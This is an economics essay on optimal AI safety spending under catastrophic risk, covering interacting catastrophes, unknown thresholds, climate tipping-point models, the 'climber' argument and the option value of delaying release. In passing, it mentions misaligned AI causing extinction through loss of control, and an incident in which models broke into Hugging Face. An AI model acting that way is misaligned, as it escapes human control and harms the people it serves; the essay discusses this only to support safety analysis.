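In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at a known future date unless society prevents them. If there were only one, society would give up 33% of its consumption, now and at that date, to prevent it. With two, society would give up 40% to prevent just one of them, because the other will make it poorer and so make prevention more valuable. But it would give up only 60% to prevent both, less than the 80% obtained by adding the two separate figures.

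Suppose that preventing either catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, since preventing one catastrophe is worth 40% of consumption. Yet society should carry out only one, because total utility is −5 if it prevents neither, −4.62 if it prevents one and −4.73 if it prevents both. After society has paid for the first project, preventing the second catastrophe is worth only 33% of remaining consumption, less than the 35% it costs.

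Martin and Pindyck extend this to catastrophes that arrive at random and can happen repeatedly. Let wᵢ be the share of consumption that society would give up permanently to prevent catastrophe i while all the others remain, and let τᵢ be the permanent share that prevention costs. They convert both into utility:

Bᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)^(1−η) − 1 and Kᵢ = (1 − τᵢ)^(1−η) − 1

When η is above 1, society should choose the set of projects that maximises

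(1 + the sum of the Bᵢ) / (the product of the (1 + Kᵢ))

Because the benefits add up while the costs multiply, a society that is already going to prevent catastrophe 1 should also prevent catastrophe 2 only if B₂/K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁. With logarithmic utility, the projects don't interact, so the ordinary test works for each one separately.

Choosing the best project first and then adding others can fail too. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, society would give up half of its consumption to prevent the first catastrophe, and preventing it would cost a third. Society would give up 37.5% to prevent either of two other catastrophes, and preventing each would cost 20%. If society could prevent only one, the first would be the best choice, and preventing all three would be better than preventing the first alone. But the best option is to prevent the second and third but not the first.

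Martin and Pindyck also apply the rule to seven real risks, using figures they describe as speculative. When η is 2, society should prevent a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. When η is 4, it should prevent the climate catastrophe, because greater risk aversion gives more weight to rare but very large losses. It should then no longer prevent bioterrorism or storms, although preventing either one alone would still be worth the cost.

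AI is not among the seven. If society adopted the five projects for η = 2, an AI safety programme costing 1% of consumption permanently would need a benefit of about 1.4% to be worth adding. With the four projects for η = 4, it would need about 4.4%. Both figures measure the benefit as if society had not yet prevented the other catastrophes. A planner can avoid these higher thresholds by estimating what the AI programme would add after everything else society is going to do, then comparing that benefit with its cost in the usual way.

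Most of the other large projects don't exist yet, and total spending on AI safety is too small to change the value of a dollar much. The argument is therefore a poor reason to reject a modest AI safety programme today, though it would be a strong objection to spending 15% of GDP on AI safety while planning similar efforts against pandemics and climate change. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, estimate that avoiding major pandemics alone is worth 10% or more of annual consumption.

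Some projects reduce several risks. A safeguard that stops an AI model from helping with biological weapons lowers the risk from AI and the risk of bioterrorism, so the planner should count both benefits against one cost. Martin and Pindyck handle such cases by treating the related catastrophes as one.

Extinction risks interact in the opposite way from losses of consumption. If something else may end humanity, surviving AI secures a shorter expected future. Suppose the planner discounts all future years at 1% a year, so that λ is 600. If other causes carry a 1% chance of extinction every year, λ falls to about 300, because the planner must also discount for that hazard. Reducing the other risks would therefore make AI safety more valuable.

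### What extreme uncertainty can justify

Extreme uncertainty can justify spending far more on safety than average damages suggest if the worst outcomes are likely enough and the spending makes them less likely. It doesn't by itself justify unlimited spending. Evidence about ordinary harms won't settle how likely the worst outcomes are. The same problem arose with the quadratic and cubic climate curves. Weitzman compares two damage formulas. If both imply a 2.5% loss of consumption at 2.5°C, one implies a 62% loss at 20°C and the other an 80% loss. With Jones's utility function, an extra dollar is worth more than three times as much after the 80% loss as after the 62% loss.

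Weitzman's own advice is more modest than unlimited spending. He wants researchers to put less effort into refining central estimates and more into finding out how fat the tail is. He also wants them to study emergency measures that could quickly thin the tail, such as cooling the planet artificially. For AI, this would favour testing for a model's worst behaviour over measuring its average behaviour. It would also favour developing reliable ways to shut a model down.

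The planner has to apply the same scrutiny to the remedies. Weitzman asks how the fat tail of climate change compares with the fat tails of nuclear power and of artificial cooling. Delaying an AI release could also cause extreme losses, for example if it let a less careful developer take the lead. If the planner assigns an unlimited loss to releasing a model and ignores the extreme risks of delay, those assumptions alone determine the answer.

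## Thresholds and sudden losses

In most of the examples so far, a little more safety spending has made harm slightly less likely or less severe. Some AI harms might instead arrive all at once, when a system's capability passes a threshold or its protection falls below one. Another dollar of safety spending could then prevent the whole catastrophe or achieve nothing.

### Three kinds of sudden loss

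When the threshold is known, the planner knows exactly where damage jumps. The capability thresholds that developers set for themselves, such as OpenAI's Critical level for hacking, come closest to this case, if damage actually jumps there.

When the threshold is unknown, the planner knows that damage jumps at some point but not where. Losing control of AI is the main candidate for such a jump. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) attribute to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky the view that human-level general AI will emerge suddenly and immediately threaten humanity's existence. Growiec and Prettner's scenario in which a misaligned AI causes extinction after acquiring a new capability also fits.

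A hazard can strike at any time, with some probability each year. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones assumes that every year of using AI carries the same risk of extinction. A yearly probability also seems a reasonable way to describe accidents and misuse, since something could go wrong on any day that people use a model.

An unknown threshold can look like a hazard to someone moving towards it. *A Deep Learning Analysis of Climate Change, Innovation, and Uncertainty* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2023) models climate damages that start to rise more steeply at an unknown temperature. The chance of this happening rises as the world warms. Steadily growing AI capabilities could create a similar pattern.

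### When nobody knows how much protection is enough

Suppose a catastrophe costs D unless society spends at least a required amount on protection. If the planner knows that this amount is 1, the best choice is to spend exactly 1 if D is larger than 1 and nothing otherwise, because spending even 0.99 would not reduce the damage.

Now suppose the requirement is unknown. The planner thinks it follows a normal distribution with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of σ. If the planner spends x and is risk neutral, the expected total cost is

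x + D[1 − Φ((x − 1)/σ)]

where Φ gives the probability that the requirement is no higher than x. Another dollar is worth spending if D times the fall in probability is more than a dollar. At the best positive x, the two are equal:

(D/σ)·φ((x − 1)/σ) = 1

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Solving for x gives

x = 1 + σ√(2 ln(D/(σ√(2π))))

The planner then has to compare this with spending nothing. In this invented example, D is 20:

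| Standard deviation of the requirement | Best spending | Chance of catastrophe after spending | Chance with no spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.1% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.9% | 98% |
| 5 | 5.8 | 17% | 58% |
| 7 | 4.6 | 30% | 56% |
| 8 | 0 | 55% | 55% |

A little uncertainty raises spending because the planner adds a safety margin to avoid falling slightly short, which would cause a loss of 20, at the risk of wasting only the excess. The margin grows until σ reaches about 4.8, when the planner spends 5.8, almost six times the average requirement.

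Beyond that point, more uncertainty lowers spending because each dollar covers a smaller part of the range where the requirement might lie. At σ = 8, another dollar lowers the chance of catastrophe by just under 5 percentage points at most. Since the catastrophe costs 20, that reduction is worth slightly less than a dollar, so no amount of spending pays for itself.

The blog Pannell Discussions gives a similar example from environmental management. If damage is known to jump when a variable passes 0.5, holding the variable at 0.49 instead of letting it rise to 0.51 prevents a disaster that would otherwise be certain. If the threshold is uncertain, the same effort might lower the probability of disaster by only 4 percentage points.

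Whether the planner should give up depends on how large the catastrophe is compared with the uncertainty. If D is 200 instead of 20, the planner spends about 18 at σ = 8 and doesn't give up until σ is close to 80. So the argument that we know too little about AI to spend money on safety holds only if we are so uncertain that another dollar has too little chance of preventing the catastrophe to be worth spending, even given the size of the loss.

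The sudden drop to zero also depends on the normal distribution, which allows the requirement to be negative. At σ = 8, there is a 45% chance that society needs no protection. If the requirement instead has a lognormal distribution with a median of 1, it is always positive, and spending never drops to zero. Spending still rises and then falls as uncertainty grows. It peaks at about 3.7, when the standard deviation of the requirement's logarithm is about 1.3, and falls to 1.6 when that standard deviation is 5 and to 0.8 when it is 10.

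Brozović and Schlenker (2011), in *Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold*, found the same pattern in a model of a polluted ecosystem, such as a lake. As uncertainty falls, the best level of precaution can first rise and then fall. They suggest that this helps explain why regulators give conflicting arguments about pollution policy under uncertainty.

The working-paper version, *Resilience, Uncertainty, and the Role of Economics in Ecosystem Management* (2007), shows how this happens in a model of a polluted lake. Society benefits from adding pollution but suffers a loss that rises with the square of total pollution. Once the total passes a threshold, the lake releases extra pollution of its own. A manager who is sure the lake will stay just below the threshold has no reason to cut pollution further. Some uncertainty makes a cut worthwhile. But if random shocks are large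 enough, the lake has about an even chance of ending up on either side of the threshold, whatever the manager does.

In Brozović and Schlenker's model, the lake can recover if pollution falls back below the threshold. They expect a manager to have a stronger reason to avoid a threshold that can't be reversed, which is one reason not to apply the falling part of their curve directly to extinction.

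### Hazards that spending can and cannot change

If a catastrophe could strike in any year, the first thing to ask is whether the planner can change the hazard. Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010), in *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, study this with a fishery. A fish left in the sea today helps produce more fish later. Without any hazard, the owner keeps the stock s at the level where

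G′(s) = r

Here G is the natural growth of the stock and r is the interest rate. At this point, the extra growth from leaving one more fish equals the return on selling it and investing the money.

Suppose the whole stock might collapse, with a constant hazard λ that fishing doesn't affect. The condition becomes

G′(s) = r + λ

The owner now catches more fish, because any fish left in the sea might disappear before anyone can catch it. The hazard has the same effect as a higher interest rate.

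If keeping more fish in the sea makes a collapse less likely, the condition is

G′(s) = r + λ(s) + λ′(s)G(s)/(r + λ(s))

The last term is negative because the hazard falls as the stock rises. This gives the owner a reason to keep more fish, which works against the higher discounting, and either effect can be larger.

Polasky and colleagues also consider a milder event, after which the fish survive but grow more slowly. A fixed hazard of this event doesn't change the best stock, because the owner can adjust afterward. If the owner can reduce the hazard, the best stock is always larger.

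The next table uses the growth curves from their illustration, a 5% interest rate and invented hazards. Without a hazard, the owner would keep the stock at 47.5% of its natural maximum.

| What happens | Hazard fixed at 10% a year | Hazard falls from 20% a year with no fish to zero at the natural maximum |
|---|---|---|
| The stock collapses | 42.5% | 62.5% |
| The stock grows more slowly | 47.5% | 51.2% |

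The 62.5% figure depends on how strongly the stock affects the hazard. If the hazard fell only from 12% to 8% over the same range, the owner would keep about 46%, which is less than the owner would keep with no hazard.

Older models of environmental catastrophe give similarly mixed answers. Polasky and colleagues group Clarke and Reed's 1994 pollution model and Tsur and Zemel's 1996 global warming model with their own case of a collapse that the owner can make less likely. According to Brozović and Schlenker, Clarke and Reed showed that an increase in risk from outside causes could raise or lower the best level of precaution. Tsur and Zemel argued that this ambiguity arises with irreversible catastrophes because more pollution makes the catastrophe more likely but also leaves society with less to lose. They found that a higher risk always leads to more caution when the event is reversible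 and causes a one-off penalty.

For AI, the fish could stand for anything society builds up now and uses later, including the safety knowledge in Gan's model. Suppose a security measure saves $1 million a year forever. At a 2% discount rate, it is worth $50 million. If there is also a 2% chance each year of a catastrophe that would make the measure useless, and the measure doesn't affect that chance, it is worth only $25 million.

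A developer that thinks a competitor will cause a disaster anyway is in a similar position. It may see the industry's hazard as fixed, which can justify putting less into long-term safety work. A planner for the whole society shouldn't reason this way, because policy can affect every developer, and so the same hazard can justify more caution.

Even a catastrophe that nobody can prevent may justify some preparation. Polasky and colleagues assume that each fish caught is worth the same, so their owner doesn't value income more after losing the stock. Van der Ploeg (2015) adds precautionary saving, in which society builds up capital before a climate disaster to soften the fall in consumption afterwards.

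### What tipping points do to carbon prices

Climate economists have put numbers on these effects by adding tipping points to DICE. A tipping point is an irreversible change in the climate that begins once warming passes some threshold. In Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, the planner believes that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between today's temperature T and an upper limit, which in their main case is 4.27°C above the level in 1900. If warming rises to T′ over the next year, the chance of crossing the threshold is

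h = (T′ − T)/(4.27 − T)

Another tenth of a degree of warming has about a 3% chance of crossing the threshold at 1°C, and about an 8% chance at 3°C. The risk rises because the planner assumes that a threshold definitely exists below a known limit, so ruling out lower temperatures makes it more likely that the threshold lies within the next step. Under the same assumption, releasing several AI models safely could make the next release more dangerous. If there might be no threshold, each safe step also makes that possibility more likely.

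A possible tipping point changes the carbon price in two ways. First, another ton of carbon dioxide makes crossing the threshold more likely. Lemoine and Traeger call this the marginal hazard effect, which equals the increase in probability multiplied by the entire loss from crossing. Second, the ton can do more or less damage after the threshold than before it, which they call the differential welfare impact. A planner who ignores the first effect will underestimate the value of prevention, even with correct damage estimates for each side of the threshold.

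In an earlier version of *Watch your step* (2014), the best carbon tax for 2015 is about $10 per ton of carbon dioxide without tipping points. The tax rises to $13.50 if crossing a threshold would double the warming that eventually follows from a given increase in carbon dioxide, and to $14 if crossing it would instead cut the rate at which carbon leaves the atmosphere by 75%. Under the best policy, peak warming falls from 3.3°C to 2.8°C in the first case and to 3.0°C in the second. In the published version, possible tipping points raise the tax more strongly in later years.

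*Tipping the Climate Dominoes* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) combines three tipping points. One makes the climate more sensitive to carbon dioxide, another weakens the natural removal of carbon from the air, and the third makes damage rise with the cube of warming instead of the square. Together they raise the 2015 carbon tax from $5.70 to $11 and the 2050 tax from $15.30 to $29.70. The change in the damage function matters most. On its own it adds $2.40 to the 2015 tax, while greater climate sensitivity adds $1.50 and weaker carbon removal adds $1.10.

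The starting tax is lower than in their earlier paper, probably because they removed Nordhaus's allowance for catastrophes from DICE's damages. Leaving it in would have counted part of the danger twice.

The effects of the three tipping points are almost additive. Cutting carbon to avoid one also helps avoid the others, which makes the combined effect smaller, but the danger that one would worsen the next slightly more than offsets this. The published version, *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (2016), reports that the three together nearly double today's optimal carbon tax, lower peak warming under the best policy by about 1°C, and raise the cost of delaying that policy until mid-century by nearly 150%.

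Cai, Lontzek and their co-authors find larger increases. In their version of DICE, the climate passes through several stages after it tips. The start of the process, its length and the final damage are all uncertain (*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, 2025). In an early study by this group, a single uncertain tipping point raises the cost of carbon by 50–200% (University of Exeter, *Act now to prevent climate change reaching point of no return*).

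The highest estimate comes from *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (2016). With five tipping points that can trigger each other, the social cost of carbon rises from $15 to $116 per ton of carbon dioxide. The $116 figure is also based on different assumptions about how policymakers respond to risk, which account for part of the increase, so the result is not directly comparable with Lemoine and Traeger's doubling.

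Cai and Lontzek (2019), in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, add uncertain economic growth and find that the social cost of carbon is highly uncertain in later years. An earlier technical report by Cai and his co-authors finds a significant probability that by 2100 the social cost of carbon will be ten times what it would be without the risks in their model. The 2015 working paper of the same title also finds that the threat of tipping raises the social cost of carbon immediately, even when the damage is modest and far in the future.

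Cutting emissions can become less valuable after the climate passes a tipping point. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020) reports that passing the only tipping point in a model abruptly lowers the social cost of carbon, because there is no longer a threshold to avoid. If tipping points are linked, passing one can raise the social cost of carbon by making the others more likely. An AI disaster could similarly lower or raise the value of further safety spending. If criminals have already copied a dangerous model, spending to keep that model secret is worth little, but stopping them from using it to steal a more capable one may be worth more than before.

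These percentages don't carry over to AI, and neither does the premium for smooth climate damages. The marginal hazard effect is more useful. A release that adds little to expected everyday harm could still add a lot to expected damages if it slightly raises the chance of an irreversible loss.

### When several groups share a threshold

The planner can choose how much everyone spends on safety, but countries and companies decide for themselves. A known threshold can help them cooperate. Suppose ten countries will each lose 20 unless they spend a total of 100 on safety. If nine of them each spend 10, the tenth should too, because it would otherwise lose 20.

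Now suppose the requirement could be anywhere between 50 and 150, with every amount equally likely. If each country spends 15, they reach 150 and are certainly safe, and together they spend less than the 200 they would lose in a disaster. But a country that cuts its spending from 15 to zero saves 15 and raises the chance of disaster by only 15 percentage points, which gives it an expected loss of 3. Each country therefore wants to leave the spending to the others, and none of them spends anything.

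Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't have this effect on risk-neutral countries. If the threshold is known to be 100 and each country is equally likely to lose 10 or 30, the average loss is still 20, so contributing 10 remains worthwhile when every other country does the same.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this difference in a 2012 laboratory experiment. Members of a group could each contribute money to a common pool, and all of them lost money if the total fell below a threshold. Groups that knew the threshold generally cooperated, even when they didn't know how large the loss would be. Cooperation collapsed in groups that knew only the range in which the threshold lay.

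In a game-theoretic study of shared resources, Diekert cites the experiment to support the idea that a catastrophic threshold can help people coordinate without a central authority. However, laboratory participants risk small amounts of money, and they can't inspect each other's work or write binding contracts, as governments can in principle.

The experiment suggests that agreeing on clear capability limits can help even if experts disagree about exactly where the danger begins. With an agreed limit, each developer knows what the others should do, and violations are easier to spot. But the real threshold is still unknown, and a developer who thinks it lies far above the agreed limit still has a reason to cross that limit. The agreement therefore needs a penalty that begins at the limit.

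### Could protection make the eventual failure worse?

In the examples above, enough protection prevents the catastrophe permanently. Cappelen and colleagues consider a case in which protection only postpones a failure. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder not to give it to her, because the chalk would help her climb higher and she would then fall from a greater height.

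They apply the same reasoning to AI. If safety work lets developers keep building more powerful systems without a serious failure, the first such failure will involve a more powerful system and do more harm. Their argument needs four assumptions:

- A serious safety failure will happen. One of their definitions is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be at the first failure, the worse we expect the outcome to be.
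- We expect AI to be more powerful at the first failure if we provide safety than if we don't.
- We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

The argument doesn't apply to most ordinary safety measures. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make the instruments more dangerous over time.

We can see how much the argument depends on timing with a simple model. Suppose AI has a constant chance h of failing each year, the damage from failure starts at 1 and grows at a rate g, and the planner discounts the future at a rate ρ. If h + ρ is greater than g, the expected discounted damage is

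h/(h + ρ − g)

Postponing an inevitable failure raises its expected discounted damage only if the damage grows faster than the discount rate. If damage grows by 5% a year and the discount rate is 1%, halving the annual hazard from 20% to 10% raises expected damage from 1.25 to 1.67 times what a failure would cause today. If damage doesn't grow, the same change lowers expected damage from 0.95 to 0.91 times that amount.

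The damage an AI can do may have a maximum. A system that can already cause human extinction can't kill more people by becoming more capable, so there is no reason to prefer that it fail sooner. Cappelen and colleagues accept that a maximum would limit the argument for earlier failure, but they doubt that extinction is the maximum, because an AI could keep people alive and torture them.

The model also leaves out what society gains before the failure. Halving the hazard from 20% to 10% increases the expected discounted time before failure from 4.8 years to 9.1. In the example with growing damage, this reduction is worthwhile if each extra year of AI is worth more than about 10% of the damage from a failure today. Cappelen and colleagues call this kind of reply "Net-Positive-Impact Holism" and consider it too speculative, since a powerful AI could use the same abilities to cure diseases or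 create them.

The assumption that failure is certain is probably the easiest to reject. If the chance of failure is 10% in the first year and halves every year after, the total chance that AI ever fails is only about 19%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety always depends on fallible people, rules and machines, which limits how far the yearly chance of failure can fall. They also think that preventing every disaster requires much more precision than causing one, and that safety could temporarily fall behind even if it usually keeps up.

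These are good reasons to doubt that the hazard will fall to zero, but they don't show that a serious failure is certain within any period that matters for policy. If the hazard settles at 1% a year, failure is certain eventually, but it takes about a century on average. Society might stop using the technology or find a safer design before then.

Another problem is that the argument focuses on the *first* failure. Cappelen and colleagues give an example in which a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but it also saves 2,000 lives, so total harm is the right comparison. They agree that this complicates the argument, but note that an attack on the village might lead the town to protect itself. They also worry that preventing early accidents could attract more investment in AI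 and bring the final disaster closer.

Developers can learn how to prevent large failures without waiting for thousands of deaths, so the lessons that small failures could teach are not a good reason to let them happen. For example, OpenAI built a new evaluation after its models broke into Hugging Face, an incident far below the 10,000-death definition. Developers can also deliberately look for failures in tests.

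Spending that reduces severity is less vulnerable to the argument, because it can reduce the harm from a fall, even one from a greater height. Cappelen and colleagues compare some measures to handles on the rock face, which make climbing easier but also give the climber something to grab as she falls. They concede that these handles could be a great idea.

Safety measures that make the timing of failure less predictable are still a concern because they can raise average damage. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before failure. A certain failure after 10 years causes damage of 100, but an even chance of failure after 5 or 15 years causes average damage of 125. Uncertainty about a cause can raise average damage through the same convexity effect. The effect would matter here only if a measure spread out the timing without reducing the damage enough to compensate.

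The climb argument is therefore a poor reason to cut safety spending in general, but it raises a problem for spending whose main effect is to let developers build more powerful systems sooner. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that policies consistent with their argument could include banning some AI research, restricting hardware or moving money away from certain kinds of safety work. If a developer uses a delay to fix one model and then releases a stronger one, the delay could still make a later failure more damaging. Limiting how capable the next model can be would reduce that damage.

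## Learning about damages before and after release

A delay can also be worthwhile because of what the planner learns in the meantime. Tests, research or limited early use may show how much harm a model does. Whether the prospect of learning is a reason to do more for safety today depends on what the planner can reverse later and where the information comes from.

### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974) and Henry (1974) pointed out that an irreversible decision removes the chance to act on later information, a loss that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

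In this invented example, a new AI system would bring benefits of $10 billion a year for two years. It has a 20% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does $40 billion of damage a year, so society's expected gain from using it is $2 billion a year. The planner is risk neutral and doesn't discount the second year. By the end of the first year, the planner will know for certain whether the system is harmful, whether or not anyone has used it. The table gives society's expected gain over both years.

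| Choice | If a release can be undone | If a release can't be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | $10 billion | $4 billion |
| Wait a year for the test results | $8 billion | $8 billion |

If the developer can withdraw the system after release, waiting only loses a year of benefits. If it can't, waiting is worth twice as much as releasing now. A planner who ignored the test results would wrongly choose to release now, because releasing a year later without them is worth only $2 billion. The results add $6 billion to the value of waiting, called the option value, because they let society avoid a 20% chance of losing $30 billion in the second year.

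If a release is irreversible, waiting is better whenever the chance of harm is above about 14%. Release would still bring a gain on average until that chance reaches 25%, so between about 14% and 25% the planner should hold back a system even though it passes a cost-benefit test.

Safety spending can also be irreversible, which is a reason to delay it. Suppose the system can't be withdrawn, but a safeguard costing $11 billion would stop the harm completely. If the developer builds the safeguard before release, society gains $9 billion. If the developer releases the system without it and builds it a year later only if the system turns out to be harmful, society gains $9.8 billion on average. Waiting is better despite the year of exposure to possible harm, because there is an 80% chance that the $11 billion would be wasted.

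This works only if the developer can still add the safeguard, and nobody can add one to every copy of a model with published weights. In that case, building the safeguard first is the best choice, ahead of the $8 billion from waiting for the test results. The planner should therefore check whether each safety measure will still be available after release. Monitoring on a company's own servers usually will be, so it is a lower priority for early funding than work that the developer has to finish before release.

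### When expecting to learn is a reason to relax

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gave a general condition for how learning changes today's choice. The later value of a little more caution today depends on what the planner believes by then. If this value is convex in the belief, better information raises its average, by Jensen's inequality, and the planner should be more cautious now. If it is concave, the planner should be less cautious.

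In the release example, having waited has no extra value if the planner later puts the chance of harm below 25%, because society would want to use the system anyway. Above 25%, that value rises linearly with the chance of harm. Because the value is flat and then rises, it is convex in the chance of harm, so learning favours waiting.

With a risk-averse planner and choices that can be adjusted by degrees, learning can have the opposite effect. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) consider a good whose consumption may cause damage in the future, while science gradually reveals how severe the damage is. They find that this progress calls for earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion:

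−u‴/u″ > 2 × (−u″/u′)

For a utility function with constant relative risk aversion γ, prudence is (γ + 1)/c and absolute risk aversion is γ/c, where c is consumption. The condition then requires γ to be below 1. With logarithmic utility, γ equals 1 and learning has no effect. Jones's utility function, with a γ of 2, fails the condition, and so does quadratic utility, which has zero prudence.

Most estimates of risk aversion are above 1, so under the utility functions that economists usually use, a planner who expects to learn more should do less now. This is surprising because many people would expect scientific uncertainty to justify early action, especially when scientists are about to reduce it.

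Suppose society has 2 units to divide between consumption today and a reserve for next year. Next year it can put the reserve into AI, which is equally likely to double it or destroy it. If society won't know which before deciding, a risk-averse planner keeps the reserve out of AI. If society will know, it uses AI only when AI is safe, so each unit in reserve becomes 1.5 units on average.

| Relative risk aversion | Reserve without learning | Reserve with learning |
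|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 (Jones) | 1.00 | 0.93 |

When relative risk aversion is above 1, learning is on balance a reason to hold a smaller reserve. It makes each unit of reserve more productive, which favors holding more, but it also makes society richer next year, and this second effect is stronger.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2005) finds that learning favours keeping options open in more cases than economists generally recognise, but not when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods. With ordinary utility functions, that reluctance accompanies high risk aversion, so this exception is consistent with the table.

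The two results don't conflict, because nothing in the reserve example is irreversible. Expecting to learn more about damages can justify delaying an irreversible release. It can also justify a smaller reserve against harms that society will be able to handle once it understands them.

### Learning as time passes

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply option value to a whole economy. In their model, AI can be used in every sector and its output grows faster than the old technology's, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, each sector already using AI has some chance of being unable to switch back. They give the example of secondary education, where it may be impossible to roll back language models even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

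The planner doesn't know whether a disaster is coming, and becomes more optimistic each year without one. In the paper's numerical example, the planner initially puts the chance that AI is disastrous at 20%. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. The planner's estimate falls to 13% after ten years without a disaster, and to 8% after twenty.

If AI and the old technology suit a sector equally well, the sector should adopt AI when

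Q_N − Q_O > μλη[Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the sector's output with AI and with the old technology, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. The left side is what the sector gains this year by using AI. On the right, μ is the chance that AI is disastrous, λ is the yearly chance that the disaster arrives if it is, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracketed term is everything society would lose if the sector were stuck with AI, including damages of δ times its AI output, discounted at the rate ρ.

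Sectors with small potential damages adopt first, and the others follow as μ falls. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damages range from one to five times a sector's output and that half of the sectors can't switch back to the old technology. If output grows at 2% a year with the old technology and 2.6% with AI, full adoption takes about 40 years. It takes almost 60 years if growth with AI is 3.8%.

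Solving their condition year by year gives more detail:

| Stage of adoption | AI output grows at 2.6% | AI output grows at 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| First sector adopts | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Half of all sectors use AI | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| All sectors use AI | Year 43 | Year 59 |

Adoption of the faster technology starts earlier because its advantage over the old one builds up sooner. After about 22 years, it falls behind adoption of the slower technology. The sectors still deciding by then have larger potential damages, and those damages grow with AI output. At a 4% discount rate, a loss that starts at $1 a year and grows forever has a present value of $71 if it grows at 2.6% a year and $500 if it grows at 3.8%. Faster growth raises the gain from adopting a year earlier by much less, so the planner waits longer to adopt.

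This result is fragile because it requires a growth rate close to the discount rate, and because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a dollar is equally valuable however rich society becomes. With Jones's utility function, faster growth raises the rate at which the planner discounts damages that grow with the economy, which could remove the paradox. The abstract of the published version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), also limits the result to large damages.

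The 40 and 60 years are also illustrative. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% chance of disaster by doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk, to allow for less severe misuses. The case for gradual adoption is more robust because it requires only some irreversibility and some learning.

Without regulation, companies in this model adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. For example, social media companies could profit from AI-generated disinformation even if it did great harm to democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that keeping AI out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date can be better than no regulation.

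### Learning only from use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about damages at the same speed whether every sector uses AI or none does. The economist Joshua Gans objects to this assumption. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024), society discovers harms only when people use the technology, and wider use reveals them sooner, so the planner learns nothing by delaying adoption.

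Suppose the system in the $10 billion example can be released to any share of users in the first year. Benefits, damages and the chance of detecting a harmful system are all proportional to that share. The table shows the best first-year share.

| How the planner learns | 20% chance of harm, reversible | 20%, irreversible | 26%, reversible | 26%, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | All | All | None | None |
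| From tests alone | All | None | None | None |
| Only from use | All | 67% | All | 47% |

At a 26% chance of harm, the system loses money on average, and a planner who couldn't learn would never release it. A planner who learns from use should release it to everyone if the release can be undone. Society loses $0.4 billion on average in the first year but gains $7.4 billion in the second, because it continues only if the system is safe. Releasing in order to learn is worthwhile up to a 40% chance of harm. (Gans's manuscript prints a formula that would give 67%, but it doesn't follow from the payoffs in his model.)

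Even if nobody can undo the release, the planner should release the system to almost half of users. This remains worthwhile up to a chance of about 29%. At a 20% chance, by contrast, irreversibility makes the planner more cautious than one who couldn't learn, since withholding the system from a third of users lets the planner decide about them later.

Spending that limits damage makes this kind of learning less valuable. If monitoring cuts the damage from $40 billion to $20 billion a year, the value of finding out whether the system is harmful falls from $6 billion to $2 billion in the 20% case. A developer with good measures for limiting damage therefore has less reason to release early to learn.

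Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work best when laboratory conditions match those outside, as with drugs and building materials. They work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A test can show whether a model will help someone make a pathogen, but it can't easily show how a social media algorithm will affect a country's politics after several years. The harms that tests can reveal include some of the worst and least reversible, so Gans's argument gives little support for releasing a model to find out whether it causes catastrophes.

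Reversibility is also a matter of degree. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) notes that people knew for decades that petrol cars polluted more than electric ones before many drivers switched. The paper nevertheless finds that making companies liable for harm often works better than banning technologies in advance. A ban can be very costly, while liability makes companies consider possible harm when they choose which technologies to develop and use.

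### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

When disasters are rare, learning from use can make a regulator too confident that a technology is safe. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the planner knows that a disaster would take 20 years to appear on average. If the true average were 200 years, twenty years without a disaster should lower the estimated chance that the technology is dangerous from 20% to only 18%, but a planner who still assumed 20 years would lower it to 8%. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) similarly notes that people grow increasingly optimistic about the risk of extreme harms, such as pandemics and market crashes, when none occur. It proposes a hard limit on how much of a technology companies can use, which the regulator adjusts as it learns.

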